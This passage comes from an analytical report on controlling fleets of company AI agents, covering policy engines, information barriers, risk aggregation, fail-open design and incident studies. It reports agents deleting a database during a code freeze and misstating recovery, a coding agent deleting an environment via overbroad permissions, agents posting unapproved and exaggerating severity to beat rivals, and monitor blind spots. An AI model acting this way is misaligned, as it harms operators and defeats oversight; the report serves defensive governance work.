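One small team ran all 140 services, so Segment's trouble didn't come from divided ownership. A central group that owned all 400 agents could lose track of them too if its tools were no better. The diverging versions of Segment's shared code also support the earlier argument for policy engines that fetch their rules from one server.

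Uber also had a remedy for duplicate work. According to Uber, anyone creating a new service had to circulate a proposal, and several engineers who knew the subject reviewed it.

| Remedy | Central or local |
|---|---|
| Written proposal for each new Uber service | Central requirement, with review by engineers who know the subject |
| Uber's list of domains and layers | Central |
| One entry point per domain at Uber | Central standard |
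| Extra checks in another team's domain at Uber | Local, in a format that the service sets |
| One version of shared code at Segment | Central |

The central remedies cover how the parts connect and leave the content of a safety check or a fare to the people who understand it.

### Connections that agents make while running

Uber later had a similar problem with agents, which led to its gateway and registry. Pelivanovic reports in *Uber Shares What Happens When 1.500 AI Agents Hit Production* that often only the team that built a system really understood it.

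A catalogue works less well for agents than for microservices. Programmers usually write the calls between microservices into the code, so engineers can draw a map of them that stays roughly right until somebody changes the code. An agent chooses its calls while it runs. Among 400 agents there are 400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800 possible pairs, and although most will never exchange a message, nobody has decided which ones will. Anthropic's incident agent made a connection of this kind when it used Slack to get another agent to write a fix. AWS's test for central review is whether an agent could affect another unit, which a reviewer can't easily judge when the connection doesn't exist yet.

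Answers that are harmless on their own can leak a secret when combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) sets up cases in which each agent holds only part of a secret. Suppose one agent can match customer numbers to names, and another can match customer numbers to products. Someone who asks both can find out who bought a glucose monitor, and so who probably has diabetes, even though neither agent revealed anything about anyone's health.

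### A rule that takes the past into account

Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that can look beyond the action in front of them. They write a rule as a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| π_j | Rule number j | No customer data to strangers |
| A | The agent's identity, with its registered purpose, owner, risk class and tools | The support agent |
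| P_i | The i steps the agent has completed in this task, with their inputs and outputs | It read a ticket and opened a customer's record |
| s\* | The action it proposes next, with its type and input | Send this text to j.doe |
| Σ | A record shared across all the company's agents | Which agents have handled billing data |

The result is the probability that the proposed action would break rule j. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can later repeat the calculation and check the decision.

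Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores most of the inputs:

π_access = 0 if τ\* is in Allowed(A), and 1 otherwise

Here τ\* is the type of the proposed action, such as "send email", and Allowed(A) is the list of types that agent A may use. The support agent may read records and send email, so both actions score 0 whatever it has just read. The Rego email rule from earlier also checks the recipient and a data label, but it doesn't use the agent's past steps or a record of other agents either.

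One of the paper's example rules scores an outgoing message by dividing the highest sensitivity level of the data involved so far by the top of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, if an agent has opened a level 3 file and then proposes to email an outsider, the email scores 3/4 = 0.75. If the most sensitive file it had opened were level 1, the same email would score 0.25.

Only two of the paper's eight example rules use the shared record. Another three depend only on the agent's identity, so the company can check them before a task starts. A team could apply six of the eight to its own agents without knowing anything about other teams' agents. Only the other two require a company-wide view, though breaches of those could be among the most damaging.

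### The adviser and the trader

Their clearest example is a bank whose advisory department knows about a pending deal and must keep that knowledge apart from its trading department. Banks call this separation an information barrier. Suppose each department has an agent:

1. The advisory agent opens the confidential deal file, which it may do. The policy engine notes in the shared record that this agent now holds deal data.
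2. The advisory agent proposes to ask the trading agent about recent activity in the target company's shares. It may delegate tasks to other agents.
3. The trading agent would look up the activity and reply, which it may also do.

After step 3, the advisory agent would hold trading information alongside the deal data. Its question might also have tipped off the trading side. Access control scores all three steps 0, and the trading team's log would show a routine request from a colleague. The barrier rule returns 1 at step 2 because the shared record lists the advisory agent as holding deal data and the proposed action involves the trading side. The engine can then stop the question before the trading agent receives it.

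In a chain this short, the advisory agent's own history shows that it opened the deal file. A rule that specified which agents belonged to the trading side could block step 2 using that history alone. The shared record matters more when another agent passes the information along. If a research agent reads the deal file and sends the advisory agent a summary, the advisory agent's history contains only the summary, perhaps with no sign of where it came from.

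The record helps in that case only if the research agent's "deal data" mark passes to the advisory agent along with the summary. Kaptein and colleagues think that at least such marks and the highest sensitivity level should pass from agent to agent, but they consider the full question of what to pass on unsolved. Their record covers active tasks, but an agent with a long-term memory could read the deal file on Monday and question the trading agent in a new task on Tuesday. The company would therefore have to keep the mark for as long as the agent remembers the file.

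The paper includes no experiments, so it can't show how often such a record would catch a real breach. The authors' company, Kyvvu, offers an engine in which updates to the record take a moment to reach every part of the system, so it can miss a breach when many agents act at nearly the same time.

### How small risks add up

An action may fall under many rules at once. Kaptein and colleagues combine the rules' scores into one:

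v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the estimated chance that the action would break a particular rule, so 1 − p is the chance that it wouldn't. Multiplying these values gives the chance that the action breaks none of the rules, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that it breaks at least one. With ten rules that each score 0.05, v is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

That calculation treats the rules as independent. If they aren't, the true chance could be much lower or higher:

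| Rules that each score 0.05 | v | Lowest possible chance of a breach | Highest possible chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The lowest figure applies if the action would break all of the rules or none. This is a realistic worry in a policy library, where the same unfamiliar email address may trigger a dozen rules. The highest figure applies if the breaches overlap as little as possible.

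Suppose the engine refers an action to a person whenever v exceeds 0.5. Thirteen rules at 0.05 each give a v of 0.49, so the action goes ahead. Somebody then tests a fourteenth rule alone, sees a harmless 0.05 and releases it. The new rule pushes v above 0.5, so actions that went through the day before now wait for a person, although no single rule would have held them.

In Kyvvu's engine, the scores serve as measures of severity and aren't yet probabilities, so a v of 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of such actions break a rule. Turning them into probabilities would require a large set of past runs in which people had marked the breaches.

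The problem is smaller than the table suggests if most rules return only 0 or 1, as Kaptein and colleagues expect. Few small scores then accumulate, and a single 1 makes v equal to 1, which is the familiar rule that any denial wins. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also let any denial win, and they avoid combined scores altogether by letting a request for human review outrank any permission.

False alarms can add up even under strict yes-or-no rules. If 100 rules each wrongly stop one legitimate email in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop about 9.5% of legitimate emails (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Each rule's owner sees only that rule's 0.1% error rate, while the support team sees almost a tenth of its legitimate emails stopped, so in this case the local team is the one likely to notice the problem.

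The framework also creates a new way for teams to interfere with each other's work. It sets one risk budget for the whole company and aims for as much useful work as possible within it. If the trading team's agents use up the budget, somebody may have to stop the support team's agent, and the framework doesn't specify whose work should stop first.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of independence. In its example, an agent tries to send an outside service a request based on two earlier messages, and a classifier estimates chances of 0.45 and 0.25 that the messages mention a protected company. An engine that tests each message against a limit of 0.50 lets both through. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that at least one message mentions the company is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about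 0.59. With no assumption about how they're related, it could be as high as 0.70.

The method, from researchers mostly at Google, calculates an upper limit of this kind for long chains of actions. On standard tests of agents, it balanced security and useful work better than earlier methods. It is sensible for leaks, where underestimating the risk is the worse mistake. But for the 30 rules in the table, it would give a limit of 1 and hold every action unless the company could say how the rules were related.

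### Tests with agents from different departments

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) measured harms between departments. Its leading example is a secret project called Titan. The research department's agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. The marketing department's agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, emails them about the Titan fix. It cannot know that the name is confidential, because only the research department's records contain that fact.

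Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, built 160 cases that contained a violation and 40 legitimate ones, using 17 agents in seven departments. Each agent knew only the data rules its own department would know. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead with 13.8% of the violations and GPT-5.4-mini with 97.5%, with the other six models in between. Newer models have since replaced these, but a marketing agent can't learn that Titan is secret through better judgement alone. The percentages come from cases designed to go wrong, so they don't measure how often ordinary work between departments goes wrong.

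Their remedy leaves each department's records where they are. Software running alongside the research agent attaches a signed token to the log entry. Before the marketing agent sends its email, the software alongside it queries the research department's software about whether the information may leave the company, and receives only a yes or a no. The token is tied to the information's origin, so it still applies after an agent has reworded "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" as "Improved login security".

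With this check, between 3.1% and 6.2% of the violations got through, depending on the model. So departments can prevent many of these harms without any one team seeing all the data, if they all use the same protocol. Someone must also have written down each restriction, because the software can't look up a spoken promise.

Wu and Gong's accuracy figures imply that the check also wrongly blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate cases, whereas participants in their user study guessed that it would block fewer than 2% of legitimate operations. The 40 cases were designed to resemble violations, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower, but the gap is large enough that a company should measure the rate before switching the check on. A language model that judged each action without information from other departments blocked none of the legitimate cases but missed 26% of the violations.

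A team that reads only what its agent sends to customers will miss many of the harms that arise between teams. *AgentLeak* (2026) examined 4,979 runs of systems with several agents. Private data leaked into the final output in 27.2% of the runs and into messages between agents in 68.8%. An audit of final outputs alone would have missed 41.7% of the violations. If the billing agent sends the support agent a full card history and the support agent leaves it out of its email, the customer sees nothing wrong, but the support agent has data it shouldn't have.

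### Enforcing rules about a sequence of actions

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a database language that can follow a chain of steps of any length, to write rules that take earlier steps into account. A rule could trace an email back to a summary, the summary to another agent's answer, and the answer to a restricted file. Evaluating these rules always produces a decision, and a company can check them for some mistakes before using them.

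*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested software that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions. Seven models were given tasks that required between 2 and 50 tool calls, with 360 runs per model under each form of enforcement. In one form, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it unchanged. This improved compliance for five of the seven models, mostly the weaker ones, while two strong models did slightly worse. A stricter form ended the run after an agent had broken the same rule three times. It gave the worst results for four of the seven models because the agents had no chance to recover.

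If the support agent asks again to send a forbidden email, the engine must still block it, but it could explain why and let the agent continue with the rest of the ticket. Some rules can only be checked at the end of a task. For example, an engine can't tell halfway through that an agent will fail to close a file it opened.

The tools in this experiment did simple arithmetic and each agent worked alone, so the results are more useful for deciding how to respond to a breach than for estimating how many breaches between teams such rules would catch.

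### Harms that leave every log clean

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that even a complete history of one run isn't always enough to detect a harm. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the user has the same free hours in each of two weeks. The assistant offers Tuesday in the week when one busy hour is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday in the week when that hour is a confidential job interview. Both slots are free, but the choice between them depends on why the user is busy, which the assistant should have kept private.

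The breach exists only in the difference between the two runs. Each run on its own is consistent with the rule, so no monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can catch this kind of breach. Nine language models approved almost all the steps when they judged them one by one, but the same models flagged the problem when they were given both runs together. None of the six existing safeguards that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

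The team that owns the assistant could find this harm before launch by running the assistant on pairs of calendars that differ only in the private reason. It would need to run each pair many times, because an agent's choices also vary by chance. A central log of individual actions would look normal even if the harm were occurring.

An agent can also harm another team by using its permissions to change work it wasn't assigned. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested two agents in a simulated security department. Each was assigned one incident with a deadline but had permission to change either, and both needed the same slot for urgent cases. Without further checks, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15.

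Software that let each agent change only its own incident stopped all the interference, and no deadlines were missed. But agents could still exaggerate the severity of their own incidents to get the slot first. When a language model approved each action instead, one such exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline, though the log would show an agent updating its own incident.

The way a platform presents actions to agents also had a large effect on whether they interfered with each other. In a second simulation, two agents competed to release software on shared machines. They never interfered when the list of suggested actions included none against the other agent's work, even though they had the tool to do so. When the list included such an action and described its benefit to the agent, and the agents' rewards depended on beating each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52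 runs. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 runs across the two simulations, though Kanchi warns that each condition had few runs.

So a platform team could bring two product teams' agents into conflict by changing a menu, and none of the three teams would have an obvious reason to suspect that change. Preventing the exaggerated severities takes a different kind of knowledge, because somebody has to compare the reported severity with the incident itself. The best person to do that is usually a specialist who has handled similar incidents, preferably one with no stake in who gets the slot.

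## What happens when a shared rule is wrong or a team's check is missing?

A badly worded menu on a shared platform can change how every team's agents behave at once. If the support team forgets to test its agent, the other 39 teams' agents are unaffected. A company's choice between shared rules and team checks therefore also determines how many teams a single failure is likely to affect.

Suppose an attacker finds a new way to hide instructions in an email attachment. If each of the 40 teams writes its own check, and each check independently has a 5% chance of missing the trick, an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 teams will miss it. There is an 87% chance that at least one team misses it, but only about one chance in 48,000 that ten or more do. If all the teams instead rely on one shared rule with a 1% chance of being wrong, the average falls to 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 teams, but there is a 1% chance that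 all 40 fail together and a 99% chance that none do.

The better choice depends on how the harm adds up:

| Cost of failure | Expected cost with team checks | Expected cost with one shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for each team that fails | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| $1 million if any team fails, however many do | About $870,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 million if ten or more teams fail, otherwise nothing | About $21 | $10,000 |

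The first row fits wrong refunds. The second fits a customer list that every agent can read, since an attacker needs only one way in. The third fits work that people can take over for a while. Clerks could stand in for two teams' agents, but not for all 40.

Real losses usually combine a cost for each failure with an extra cost when many teams fail together. If each failure costs $10,000 and the extra cost applies when ten or more teams fail together, the shared rule is cheaper on average until that extra cost reaches about $1.6 million.

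These results depend heavily on the assumed 1% error rate for a central rule. Security specialists who write and test one rule against hidden instructions should do better than 40 teams improvising, but a central rule about refunds could easily be wrong more than 5% of the time. If both arrangements had a 5% error rate, both would average two failures, but a company could usually cope better with separate failures than with 40 at once.

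The assumption that teams err independently is also doubtful, because they may use the same language model, copy the same template or follow the same bad advice. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the trick fools every team, and each team otherwise misses it 3.1% of the time. Each team's overall chance of missing it is still about 5%, but all 40 fail together at least 2% of the time, twice as often as with the shared rule.

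A failure in one team's checks can also last longer than a failure in a shared rule. When a shared rule blocks every agent's email, people complain within minutes, and one correction fixes the problem for everyone, but a gap in one team's checks may bother nobody. Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project with Anthropic's Claude, and nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). A fault that affects one agent for five months adds up to about 3,600 agent-hours, while one that stops 40 agents for an hour adds up to 40. The worst case is a shared rule that wrongly allows something, because it affects every team and nobody complains.

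### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

A well-documented failure of shared policy data, involving ordinary software rather than AI agents, happened at Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies. Google's incident report describes the sequence of events in detail. Ventrata, a customer whose checkout had failed, reposted the report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

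Requests to Google's cloud services pass through Service Control, a system that checks whether the caller has permission and is within its usage quota. Each region runs its own copy, which reads policies from that region's database.

On 29 May, Google added code for an extra quota check and released it region by region. The gradual release did not reveal the fault in the code because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into the databases. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the change to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle a blank field, so the checking system crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same blank field and crashed again.

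| Time from the start | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They know the cause |
| 25 minutes | An off switch for the new check is ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The off switch is in place, and the smaller regions are recovering |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The checking system has recovered in us-central-1, one of the larger regions |

The large region took longer to recover because all its restarting copies queried the same database at once and overloaded it. The incident lasted 7 hours 27 minutes, including the after-effects on other Google products, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reported that it hit OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare, among other companies. Google needed about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down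 its status page.

Google then froze policy changes. It promised to copy data worldwide in stages, with time to spot a fault, and to keep new code in critical programs switched off until someone enabled it. It also promised to redesign the checking system to let requests through when a check breaks.

Google had released the code gradually and the data all at once. A policy library has the same division, with the engine as the code and the rules as the data. If engines fetch new rules every few seconds, a bad rule would reach all 400 agents almost as quickly as Google's blank fields reached every region. The comparison is weaker for rules that are wrong but don't cause a crash. Google's engineers had a crash to investigate, whereas an email rule with the wrong list of addresses would keep returning normal-looking decisions.

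### What the gateway should do when the engine is down

If the policy engine doesn't respond, the gateway can either block the action (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). Kaptein and colleagues point out that an engine that blocks every task prevents all violations but also all useful work. An engine that lets everything through allows the useful work but prevents no violations.

Failing open is sensible for Google's quotas, because it usually just lets some customers exceed their limits for a while, but it is a poor choice for the support agent's email. Suppose delaying an email costs $1, and one unchecked email in 100,000 causes a leak that costs $1 million. Letting an unchecked email through then costs $10 on average, so the gateway should hold it. The true risk may be higher, because an attacker who knows the system fails open has a reason to crash the engine first.

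Blocking isn't always the cautious choice, however. If an agent freezes customers' accounts when somebody steals a password, blocking that agent helps the thief. The company should therefore decide for each kind of action:

| Action | While the engine is down |
|---|---|
| Search the staff handbook | Let it through |
| Email an account history | Hold it until the engine returns |
| Issue a refund | Hold it, or send it to a clerk if it is urgent |
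| Freeze a hijacked account | Let it through and tell a person |

The gateway needs its own copy of this table because it can't request it from an engine that has stopped. It can often avoid the choice by using the last rules that worked. That helps if the server that delivers new rules is down, but not if the engine crashes on every request.

Once the engine recovers, hundreds of held emails may reach it in the same second and overload it again, as happened in Google's large region. To prevent this, senders usually wait about one second before retrying, then about two, four and eight, with some random variation so that they don't all retry together. The off switch for agents should also run on systems separate from the gateway, or it could fail along with it, as Google's status page did.

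### Gradual rollout, a way back and separate copies

A company can keep most of the benefit of a shared rule by trying it on a few teams before giving it to all 40. Suppose two teams use each new rule for a day, and the company has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in that time. The chance that a wrong rule reaches all 40 teams falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the average number of teams that fail falls from 0.4 to about 0.1.

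The two teams must have agents whose actions trigger the rule. A trial of a rule about emailing couriers will reveal nothing if neither team's agents email couriers, just as Google's gradual release revealed nothing about code that never ran. Like log-only mode, a live trial may not include an attack, so the company still needs stored test cases.

Gradual rollout delays good rules as well as bad ones. If attackers have broken into the courier's systems, 38 teams shouldn't wait a day for the ban on emailing it. An urgent ban can go to every team at once if it is narrow, because removing it later undoes most of the harm it causes. A rule that gives agents more freedom can nearly always wait for a gradual rollout, and removing it later doesn't undo a leak it allowed.

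The company also needs a way to restore the previous rules quickly. Google had built its off switch in advance and knew the cause after ten minutes, but needed another half hour to put the switch in place everywhere. A platform team that has never practised restoring previous rules will probably be slower.

Separate copies of the engine limit the damage from a crash. After a human error caused an outage of its S3 storage in 2017, AWS wrote about splitting services into small partitions, called cells, so that engineers can thoroughly test recovery in even the largest services, Data Center Dynamics reported. With eight engines for 400 agents, one crash would stop 50 agents. But Google already had a separate copy in each region, and all of them crashed because they received the same bad data. Copies protect against a bad rule only if they receive it at different times.

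A team's own check can back up the central rule without repeating its mistakes. If the shared rule is wrong 1% of the time, each team's check misses 5% of faults, and the errors are independent, both fail for a given team 0.05% of the time. Among 40 teams, an average of 0.02 would have both fail. However, two checks raise more false alarms than one.

### Replit's deleted database

The Replit deletion that Rabanser and colleagues cite happened in July 2025, nine days into a 12-day experiment by the investor Jason Lemkin. The agent deleted a database that held executive contacts, even though Lemkin had ordered a code freeze. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it manually. A Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says instead that Replit recovered the data.

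Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't dispute the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Masad also promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported.

The automatic separation, a central control built into the platform for every customer, would have prevented this deletion. An experienced software team might have given the agent a copy of the data to work on, but someone building an app alone has no colleague to suggest it. The case is only a partial guide to internal agents because it involved a vendor's agent working for a customer.

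### Amazon's outages and the dispute over sign-offs

The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 Amazon's engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted an AWS service for 13 hours, according to Reuters. The Stack reported that a senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

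Amazon instead blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

The two sides disagree more about blame than about how the failure happened. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026) reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it pushes changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon had a check, but a badly configured role let the agent bypass it.

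Amazon is right that a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment. Software that requires a second person's approval before anyone deletes a live system, whatever their role, would have stopped either Kiro or a person. Amazon later required peer review for production access, which combines a central rule with a local reviewer. That reviewer might have noticed that the role was too broad, but probably wouldn't have predicted that Kiro would delete the environment.

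In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one that locked customers out of checkout for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, compared the press reports with Amazon's replies. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting that was to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

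Both accounts could be accurate, because Amazon's denial covers the outages of about a week and the deleted line covered months. Accounts also differ on new approvals. Fortune (2026) repeated the Financial Times's report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. But internal documents described a 90-day "reset" for about 335 critical systems, with extra approvals, more documentation and automated checks, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The reset and the denial are compatible if the extra approvals apply to every critical change, whether or not an engineer used AI.

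The team that owns a wiki page can recognize when it is out of date, which a policy engine can't do. But Amazon said the problem was that its systems let one team's error have a broader impact than it should have. A central limit on how far a change can spread before somebody checks the results would address that. Extra sign-offs are less certain to help, because the evidence that outside approval reduces failures is weak.

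### Wrong advice from an agent at Meta

The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) describes an incident in March that year involving an internal agent. An engineer used the agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum, and it posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson said the agent had only given an answer, and that the employee who acted on it could have avoided the problem with other checks.

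A gateway rule requiring approval before an agent posts to a forum would have been easy to write, but it might not have prevented the exposure, because the engineer could have read a plausible answer and approved it. A mandatory review of the resulting change by someone who knew the system would have had a better chance, and it would also have guarded against bad advice from a person.

### Why published incidents are a biased sample

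These cases can show how a failure happened, but not how often each kind happens. Outsiders learn mostly about dramatic failures at well-known companies. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported on an agent with access to a production server. The news won't cover an agent that refunds a small shop $90 too much, or one that a policy engine stopped in time.

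Even the reported cases rest on partial information. AWS never released its internal report on the Kiro incident, so the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The OECD's incident monitor classified the Meta case from a press article, and the AI-generated summary in its *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) leaves out the employee who acted on the advice. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the agents that caused no trouble.

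The bias may also distort the comparison between central and local control. A company has to explain itself when a shared system fails in public, as Google's did, but outsiders may never hear of a bad rule that stops 400 internal agents for an hour. A company that looks harder for incidents will also seem less safe. Suppose one company has 20 incidents a year and finds 18 of them through a central log, while another has 40 and finds 12 through scattered records. The second company would report a third fewer incidents despite having twice as many.
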